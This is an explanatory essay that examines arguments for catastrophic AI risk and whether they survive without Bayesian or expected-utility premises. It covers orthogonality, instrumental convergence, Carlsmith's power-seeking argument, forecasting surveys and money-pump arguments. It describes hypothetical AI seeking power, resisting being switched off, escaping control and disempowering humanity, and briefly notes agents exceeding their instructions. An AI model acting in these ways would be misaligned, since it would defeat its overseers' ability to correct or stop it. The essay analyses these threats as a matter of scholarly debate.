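# Which arguments for AI risk survive without Bayesian or rationalist premises

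## The usual case for AI risk and its disputed premises

The AI risk that most worries philosophers and policymakers is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will do harm on a very large scale. In the best-known argument for taking it seriously, machines more intelligent than people escape human control, possibly causing human extinction. The argument developed among writers who assign probabilities to events that have never happened, compare actions by multiplying those probabilities by what is at stake, and often picture an advanced AI as a machine that does the same in pursuit of a fixed goal. Many of these writers belong to the rationalist community, a loose movement around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong. The community treats this way of reasoning as the standard for thinking well, but many people reject some or all of it. Whether they still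 have reason to worry about AI depends on how much of the argument relies on it.

The worry is older than the rationalists. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and at some stage take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, which he called an intelligence explosion. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a cleverer one, which could then do the same.

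The disputed ideas came later. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them, such as protecting itself from harm and acquiring resources. He also argued that systems able to improve themselves would come to represent their goals as utility functions, the numerical scores for outcomes that economists use. Yudkowsky set out the case in a 2008 book chapter, and Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) gave a short version in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They dismissed robot rebellion as science fiction and worried instead about AI that is indifferent to people. They argued that people need scarce resources to live, that an AI might have other uses for those resources, and that many designs that look safe at first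 could wipe people out as a side effect of pursuing their goals.

### The argument in two premises

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this reasoning into two named theses, and most later discussion starts from his wording. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, boil the standard argument down as follows:

- Premise: AI far more intelligent than people is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
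- Premise: any level of intelligence can go together with any goal.
- Conclusion: such an AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning that things could go as badly as the extinction of the species.

The premise about goals is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that intelligence and final goals (what an agent pursues for its own sake) are independent, with a few odd exceptions. A highly intelligent machine could have counting grains of sand or making paperclips as its only final goal. Bostrom meant this as a claim about what is possible in principle, not about which goals an actual AI will have or how hard engineers would find it to give a machine the goal they want.

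Taken literally, the two premises leave a gap, because an uncontrollable AI that could have any goal might happen to have a harmless one. Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is meant to fill that gap. According to this thesis, agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and power. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot cannot fetch the coffee once somebody has switched it off. Similarly, a chess machine would play better with more computing power. If these means are useful for nearly every goal, an AI could come into conflict with people without having a hostile goal.

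Both theses have critics. Müller and Cannon accept each of their two premises separately but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each, an objection Häggström rejects. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines leading defences of instrumental convergence and finds none strong enough to support the argument's conclusion about human disempowerment. Some sceptics grant part of the case. Yudkowsky challenged the economist Caplan to say which statements he denied, and Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge.

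### The argument in six premises

Carlsmith (2021) gives a longer and more careful version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. The premises concern the years up to 2070, and each takes the earlier ones as given. The short labels below are Thorstad's. The right-hand column shows Carlsmith's credences, which are his degrees of belief expressed as probabilities.

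| Label | Premise | Credence, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but which still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% |
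| Disempowerment | This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe by this route. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He called the figures unstable and offered them mainly to make disagreement easier. Whether such figures mean anything is a separate dispute. Without the probabilities in the right-hand column, the premises still form a chain of claims that a reader can accept or reject one at a time.

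Carlsmith had already tried to avoid models of "utility function maximization", and he relied less than some earlier writers on a sudden leap in AI capabilities or on one actor coming to dominate the world. He still argued that capable planners with many different objectives would have reason to gain and hold power. For him, this separates the danger from an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, while a capable system with a bad objective might work against the people who want to stop it. A system is called misaligned if it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its makers and users did not intend and would reject.

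Versions of this argument now dominate the field. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review power-seeking as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar case for a popular audience in five claims. Critics can dispute almost any premise in the table. Thorstad notes that some doubt anyone could build powerful enough machines by 2070, others question whether the worst kinds of disempowerment would occur, and a few philosophers would deny that a future without humanity is a catastrophe. He himself disputes instrumental convergence, because the leading arguments for Alignment Difficulty and for Power-Seeking both draw on it.

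### Credences, Bayes' theorem and expected utility

Someone who holds credences needs a rule for changing them when evidence comes in, and the usual rule is Bayes' theorem. Suppose a foundry knows from its records that 1 casting in 100 has a hidden crack. Its scanner flags 90% of the cracked castings and, wrongly, 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 castings, 100 have cracks, and the scanner flags 90 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. So 90 of the 585 flagged castings really have cracks, which is about 15%. With C for a crack and F for a flag, the same sum reads:

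P(C | F) = P(F | C) × P(C) ÷ P(F) = 0.90 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

The flag raises the probability of a crack from 1% to 15%. Nobody disputes this arithmetic, because the theorem follows from the ordinary rules of probability and the starting figure of 1% came from counting castings. People disagree about using the theorem where there is nothing to count. The Bayesian premise is that rational belief about any event, even an unprecedented one, takes the form of credences, or degrees of belief, that a person updates by Bayes' theorem. Someone who accepts this premise may start from 1% for the end of human control over AI, just as the foundry starts from 1% for cracks, although the figure for AI is a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. A critic can use the theorem routinely and still reject that step.

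The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A venture with a 10% chance of gaining 100 and a 90% chance of losing 5 has an expected utility of 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, so by this measure it is better than doing nothing. People in the AI debate use expected utility to decide how much a small chance of an enormous loss should count. Even Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument, call existential risk worth investigating "given the very large utility loss at stake". Theorists also use expected utility to model the AI itself, as a machine that always picks the action with the highest expected utility by its own scoring. Someone can accept either use without the other, for example by thinking that governments should weigh AI policy by expected utility while doubting that any AI will work that way.

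One can also take the outside view, which means estimating how likely something is from how often similar things have happened, leaving its details aside. For example, someone who wants to know when a new railway will open can look up how late earlier railways were. Those earlier railways are the reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar. The outside view gave Carlsmith some doubt about his own argument, because he suspected that visions of the future as specific as his generally turn out wrong. The right reference class is much less clear for advanced AI than for railways.

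### Weighing evidence without being a Bayesian

People can reason carefully about evidence for or against a danger without accepting the Bayesian premise, and they often do. Aircraft engineers test a wing by loading it to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. If it breaks early, they redesign it, and nobody has to state a credence that the wing is safe. In *R v Adams*, an English criminal case of the 1990s that depended on DNA evidence, the defence had an expert teach the jurors Bayes' theorem. The Court of Appeal disapproved, holding that jurors should apply their common sense and knowledge of the world to the evidence, without a formula.

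Frequentist statisticians define a probability as how often something would happen over many repetitions, so they don't assign one to a one-off claim about the world. Suppose a foundry assures a customer that at most 1% of its castings have cracks, and the customer cuts open 200 picked at random and finds seven cracked. If the foundry were right, fewer than five in a thousand such samples would contain seven or more cracked castings. The customer therefore rejects the foundry's claim without assigning it a probability.

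Test results, incident reports, records and known mechanisms are ordinary evidence, meaning that engineers, accident investigators and historians accept them whatever they take probability to be. A convinced Bayesian will reply that the engineer, the juror and the customer are all doing rough Bayesian calculations without knowing it, or that they ought to be. That may be true, but it is a theory of why their reasoning works, and they can agree that the wing failed without agreeing on the theory. Ordinary evidence, however, comes from things people have tested, counted or watched, and nobody has observed an AI disempowering humanity.

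### What it takes to survive without a premise

An argument survives the removal of a premise if its conclusion still follows from the remaining premises, and if someone who rejects the removed premise can accept the rest. Without orthogonality, the two-premise argument fails the first condition. The remaining premise is that superintelligent AI is coming and that people could not control it. This does not establish that the AI would be dangerous, because it might be kind.

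A defender could repair the argument with a different premise, such as that present methods do not reliably give an AI the aims its makers intend. Someone who believes that great intelligence brings moral insight can accept this about today's systems and still expect a superintelligent system to correct its own aims. For that person, the repaired argument supports only a narrower conclusion, about systems that fall short of such insight. Müller and Cannon end up close to this position, since they grant that highly capable AI could do "significant damage" if people design or use it badly.

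The condition about acceptance rules out arguments that reword a disputed premise without removing it. A writer might delete the words "utility function" and instead describe a system that pursues a single goal as far as it can, regardless of the consequences. Anyone who doubted that an AI would maximise utility will doubt this too, so the argument still depends on the same premise. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* makes a more thorough attempt to remove such premises. It outlines a case for concern that doesn't rely on agency, goals or any assumption about how fast AI takes off, and starts from the power people gain by developing AI and the history of quick increases in human power. An argument that passes the test may still be unsound, because its remaining premises may be false for reasons unrelated to Bayes or utility.

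### Three conclusions

An argument that loses a premise can often still support a weaker conclusion, so it helps to distinguish three claims. The weakest is the serious-harm claim, that AI will cause harm on the scale of major disasters, by accident or misuse, unless practice improves. The next is the loss-of-control claim, that people may lastingly lose the ability to correct or stop powerful AI systems or the institutions that run on them. The strongest is the extinction claim, that advanced AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity if people build it by present methods.

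*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that critics and proponents alike use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as though they meant the same thing. It also separates two routes to the worst outcomes. One is through accidents and misuse, such as someone using AI to help make a biological weapon, and the other is through AI that adopts goals contrary to human interests. The first route requires no thesis about what an AI would want. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the paper, calls the destruction of humanity by AI "very unlikely and speculative", but that judgement doesn't count against the claim that AI could cause serious harm.

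Carlsmith's premises keep the levels distinct. Power-Seeking covers damage of $1 trillion, which he equates with about six Hurricane Katrinas. Only Disempowerment involves the permanent loss of human power, and he gave the step between the two a credence of only 40%. He argues for the loss-of-control claim and judges the chance disturbingly large, but he does not assert the extinction claim, since a chance of 5% or 10% is far from "probably". *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, goes further and concludes that superhuman AI would by default be likely to bring about a future as bad as extinction, though its page describes the argument as "suggestive but not watertight".

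Each argument for AI risk has to be judged by which of the three conclusions it supports and which premises it requires. An argument built on test results and accident records might establish the serious-harm claim beyond reasonable doubt without supporting the extinction claim at all. Another might support the extinction claim, but only by using a premise that half its audience rejects.

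## Whether AI catastrophe can be given a probability

Unlike the foundry's 1%, Carlsmith's 5% doesn't come from a count of past cases. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no estimate of AI extinction has a comparable basis. They object to governments acting on such estimates, because a state that restricts what people may build owes them a reason, and a number without a method isn't a reason. If somebody announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before preparing. Even a convinced Bayesian can accept this argument, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving a one-off event a probability.

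A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic of a probability by counting past cases, deriving the figure from a model, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three methods fail for human extinction from AI.

### Counting, modelling and judging

Insurers set a driver's premium from the accidents of similar drivers. They have to decide which drivers are similar, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Similar cases are harder to find in politics. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, suggested that forecasters could still compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial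 revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike big enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. This works because the physics of rocks and dust is known. Forecasters have no such theory for AI. Some have tried to date human-level AI by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain and then estimating how much a brain uses. Even if they got the date right, they still wouldn't know whether people could control the machine.

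The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. Carlsmith's estimate has the form of a model, since he multiplies six probabilities, but it rests on judgement because all six are his own credences. Narayanan and Kapoor call such figures "feelings dressed up as numbers". A Bayesian can accept probabilities of this kind, but other people still need a reason to act on them.

### How the choice of cases decides the answer

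Someone taking the outside view might hope to avoid judgement by counting whatever cases there are. A standard formula for this is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened s times in n cases, the probability that it happens in the next case is:

P = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace treated every underlying rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, updated on the observed cases by Bayes' theorem, and took the average. The resulting probability is one half before any cases are observed, and it stays above zero however many cases pass without the event.

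If there has been no catastrophe in 100 past cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next case will be one. If there has been none in 10, it gives 1/12, or about 8%. The second estimate is about eight times the first only because the list of cases is shorter, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Changing the kind of case makes a much bigger difference:

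| Reference class | Cases | Catastrophes | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the end of the world | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Technologies that transformed society | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| Other human species since ours began to spread | 4 | 4 | 83% |

The first two counts are round numbers chosen for illustration. The third comes from the remains of Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small humans of Flores and Luzon. All four lived within roughly the last 100,000 years and disappeared as *Homo sapiens* spread, though researchers dispute how much our ancestors contributed to their extinction.

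Each class has a flaw. A list of extinction predictions can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success, so survivors would find the same record in a dangerous world as in a safe one. The list of technologies could include thousands of patented inventions instead of ten famous ones, which would push the estimate below 0.1%. The estimate also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. No technology has killed everyone, but a pesticide plant at Bhopal in 1984 and the Banqiao dam in China in 1975 each killed thousands of people. If chemical plants and dams are two of the ten technologies, the rule gives 3/12, or 25%, for harm on that scale. The Neanderthal case differs from AI because Neanderthals didn't design or train *Homo sapiens* and had no way to switch them off.

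Choosing between these classes requires deciding whether advanced AI is more like a rival species or a steam engine. That means arguing about how AI systems behave and whether people can stop them, which the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary. So it is poor reasoning to dismiss AI risk because past prophecies failed, or to expect the worst because the Neanderthals died out. Past cases may still show how a kind of harm comes about, which doesn't require counting how often it has happened.

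### What people estimate, and what they were asked

The probabilities people give for AI catastrophe come from judgement, and some of those people say so. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of doom at 10% to 20% in August 2026. In the same interview, Hinton said that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". Scribner also notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others, so an estimate means little unless the outcome is defined.

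The most systematic recent figures come from a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. It describes two possible worlds in 2030, one where progress has been slow and AI is only a capable assistant, and one where progress has been rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

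The Forecasting Research Institute had run two earlier exercises. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers a smaller project from 2023, which brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI. That year, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the answers to one of the survey's extinction questions.

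| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2% in the slow world, 10% in the rapid one |
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| Worried participants, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
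| Sceptical participants, 2023 | Same | 0.12% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 0.38% |

The medians leave out much of the disagreement. In 2022 the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. In the 2023 project, debate narrowed a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one.

The same people disagreed much less about weaker claims. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years and widened the outcome to include major declines in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. In 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Fifty deaths is a much lower threshold than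 the one in the serious-harm claim. Still, the superforecasters, who in 2022 had been far less worried than the experts about extinction, thought this event slightly more likely than the experts did.

Some of the more striking differences between surveys come from their different thresholds for catastrophe. Scribner reproduces a chart from a study of 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% for the years 2025 to 2030. That study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity, gave 1% by 2030 even in the rapid scenario. Organisers can also make mistakes in wording their questions. The institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel, needed a correction after readers found an error in how it had framed one question.

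The extinction figures from laboratory staff are individual statements, many of them published in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Another researcher at the company put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10% (McGreevy, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%.

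People outside these companies differ even more. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Roman Yampolskiy, another AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

People who volunteer a figure may differ from their colleagues, and such selection can greatly affect the average. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 survey question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean.

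In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking scientists for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In mid-2024 they instead asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 researchers in the final sample, about 3,700 wrote an answer, and only 3% named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 11%. This is compatible with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or propaganda. Both surveys predate a great deal of progress in AI.

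Other surveys have asked whether the risk is acceptable or what should be done about it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (September 2026) reported that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

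### Whether a good record would help

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that past successes are not enough reason to trust a forecaster who has no method for estimating the probability of very rare events. Forecaster F knows the true probability of everything and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overestimates a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and never by more than a percentage point, so their track records would be almost the same.

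A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The logarithmic rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster who can't decide between one in a million and 1% is safer saying 1%.

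The problem is less severe for higher estimates. By the same formula, a forecaster who never went below 10% would stand out after roughly ten thousand forecasts under the logarithmic rule. That is still a lot, and skill at predicting elections might not carry over to predicting superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high for social reasons. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it may be more likely to take up forecasting. This is reason to expect a bias, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. Their essay deliberately leaves out reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict AI bears the burden of proof. That is a political principle, and medicines regulators apply the opposite one, requiring the maker to show that a drug is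 safe before selling it.

### The forecasters' reply

Forecasters reply that everyone estimates risks, including people who refuse to use numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one, since a word like "unlikely" can mean 5% to one person and 30% to another. But numbers don't always remove the vagueness. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times smaller before calling themselves techno-optimists.

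Numbers do make it easier to see people change their minds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% by late January, then jumped to 70% on February 11, 2022, when some commentators were still saying there would be no invasion. Russian troops crossed the border on February 24. The case suggests that forecasters can make useful predictions without an agreed reference class. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of human extinction from AI, since countries have invaded one another many times and the question was resolved within weeks.

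Forecasts can also show where two people disagree. Suppose one puts the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a million and the other at 10%. If the first would go up to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled attack shut down a national power grid, and the second would barely move, then the second probably already expected such an attack. They can then argue about how likely such an attack is, which is a more immediate question than the probability of catastrophe.

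A reader of the essay raised a different objection, asking whether the uncertainty weakens arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this, since unreliable numbers don't show that the risk is low. They would do better to rely on their other recommendation, which is to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk levels.

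### The critical rationalist objection

Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, known as critical rationalists, reject the Bayesian premise itself. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper argued that scientists propose bold theories and then try to refute them. He called a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated", but he didn't think the tests made it more probable. One of his reasons was that more informative theories are less probable. "It will rain here this year" is more probable than "it will rain here at noon tomorrow", but the second claim is more useful and easier to test. If scientists wanted high probabilities, they would prefer the first. Critical rationalists can still use probabilities for dice or asteroids, where they can calculate them from a well-tested theory, but there is no such theory for AI catastrophe.

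Bayesians can reasonably reply that engineers trust a much-tested theory of metal fatigue over an untried one, which is hard to explain if surviving tests gives no reason to expect future success. Philosophers have argued over this for decades without settling it, but much of AI safety work can go ahead without an answer. For example, "Operators can always shut this system down" is the kind of bold claim Popper favored, and a single well-documented failure would refute it.

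Popper's other argument, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), is against long-range forecasts. He argued that the course of history depends on what people discover, and that nobody can know today what scientists will discover in thirty years, because knowing it would mean having already discovered it. The physicist David Deutsch developed the point in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) by distinguishing prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. By this standard, a probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 is prophecy, because the outcome depends on inventions that nobody has made, both in AI and in methods for controlling it.

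The argument is strong against confident dates and precise probabilities, but people can sometimes forecast how fast knowledge will grow without knowing what it will contain. A patent office, for example, can plan for next year's applications without knowing what inventions they will describe. Even Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting well-defined AI milestones. The argument also rules out predicting that engineers will learn to control advanced AI before they need to. Deutsch holds that, with the right knowledge, people can solve any problem that the laws of physics allow them to solve, but he doesn't promise that they will find that knowledge in time.

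### Whether AI without creativity is harmless

Some critical rationalists also claim that AI without creativity cannot be dangerous. This doesn't follow from anything Popper wrote about probability. It draws on Deutsch's view that people are distinguished by their creativity, the ability to come up with new explanations. On this view, a program without creativity can't outwit people, because they can always think of something it can't. A program with creativity would be a person, able to learn from criticism as other people do, and we would have no more reason to fear it than to fear them.

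Harmful things don't need to explain anything, which is a problem for the first half. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs designed by chemists who understand them very well. Deutsch himself accepts that evolution creates knowledge without explanations. An uncreative program can also do great damage when a creative person uses it.

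It may also become hard to maintain that AI lacks the relevant ability. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If the people who expect this are right, either such an AI is creative or creativity isn't necessary for some of the most powerful things people do.

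The second half is little reassurance, because people with the full human capacity for criticism have started wars and run death camps. A digital person could also copy itself, which humans cannot do. A critical rationalist may hope that open argument would lead such a mind to good values, but this reopens the dispute over whether intelligence and goals are independent.

### Arguments with and without a number

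Some arguments for AI risk need a probability. The clearest case is the claim that even a tiny chance of extinction should outrank everything else, because extinction would prevent all the lives that might follow. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God. The claim depends on multiplying the loss by its probability, so it fails without a credible probability. Ranking dangers by size also requires credible probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the rapid scenario the median expert would attribute about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI, but a reader who doesn't trust the underlying forecasts has no reason to trust that fraction. Carlsmith's overall risk estimate depends on such probabilities too, though his six premises don't.

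The extinction claim is a harder case because it contains the word "probably". An engineer can say, without a figure in mind, that a bridge will probably collapse under twice its design load, because she knows how steel fails. Anyone making the extinction claim without a number needs a mechanism about as well understood. The surveys wouldn't support the claim, since their medians are all far below half.

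Other arguments don't use a probability. Instrumental convergence, for example, is true or false whatever the odds of disaster. Evidence that AI agents exceed their instructions, or that companies skip safety checks when rushed, can justify fixing those faults, just as a broken wing justifies redesigning an aircraft. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but gave no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the statement but call it "admirably blunt".

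## Whether an advanced AI must maximise expected utility

Someone who refuses to put a probability on catastrophe may still be told that theory settles how an advanced AI will behave. On this view, any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility. The usual reasoning for this is the coherence argument, which has three steps:

1. Other people can exploit an agent that does not maximise expected utility, by offering it a series of trades that it will accept and that leave it worse off by its own standards.
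2. Advanced AI will avoid exploitation.
3. So advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

Omohundro made an early version of the argument, and Yudkowsky developed it. It is attractive because it doesn't depend on how the AI works. If it succeeds, it covers every advanced mind, including ones that nobody has designed yet. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, still gives "coherence theorems" as one answer to the question of why agents would maximise utility. The conclusion is only about behaviour, so an AI could satisfy it without storing or calculating any utilities.

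### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem behind the argument dates from the 1940s and is the work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. There are four axioms:

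- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p above 0 and below 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that:

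X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y)

Here EU(X) is the expected utility of X, and u is the value of each outcome. The values of u come from the preferences. Suppose a customer would like a parcel today, would accept it tomorrow and would hate to wait a week. Let u be 1 for today and 0 for next week. If the customer is indifferent between getting it tomorrow for certain and an 80% chance of today with a 20% chance of next week, then u for tomorrow is 0.8. A coin toss between today and next week has an expected utility of 0.5, so the customer will choose tomorrow.

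People often break the axioms. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. If the utility u of getting nothing is set at 0, the first choice requires 0.11 × u(£1m) to be more than 0.10 × u(£5m) and the second requires it to be less, so no utility function fits both.

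The theorem doesn't involve trades or losses, and it doesn't show that any person or machine has preferences that satisfy its axioms. To apply it to AI, someone has to argue that breaking the axioms harms an agent. The standard argument uses a money pump, a series of trades that drains an agent's resources.

### Two money pumps

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates the simplest money pump with fruit. An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a quince, another penny to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has its original apple and three fewer pennies, and a trader can repeat the cycle until the agent's money runs out.

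This is a good argument against circular preferences, since the agent wanted every one of those trades. The second pump, aimed at agents that break completeness, is less convincing. Suppose a graduate can't rank a career in law against a career in music. If she were merely indifferent, an extra £500 a year for the law job would make her prefer it. It doesn't, so her preferences are incomplete. She prefers the law job with the extra £500 (A+) to the law job without it (A), but can't rank the music job (B) against either.

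She starts with an offer of A+, which is the same job as A with more money. She may agree to swap it for B, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B, and may then agree to swap B for A. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with A when she could have kept A+.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that her preferences allow these trades but don't require them. She can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A+, she refuses A and keeps B. Refusing A doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred A to B.

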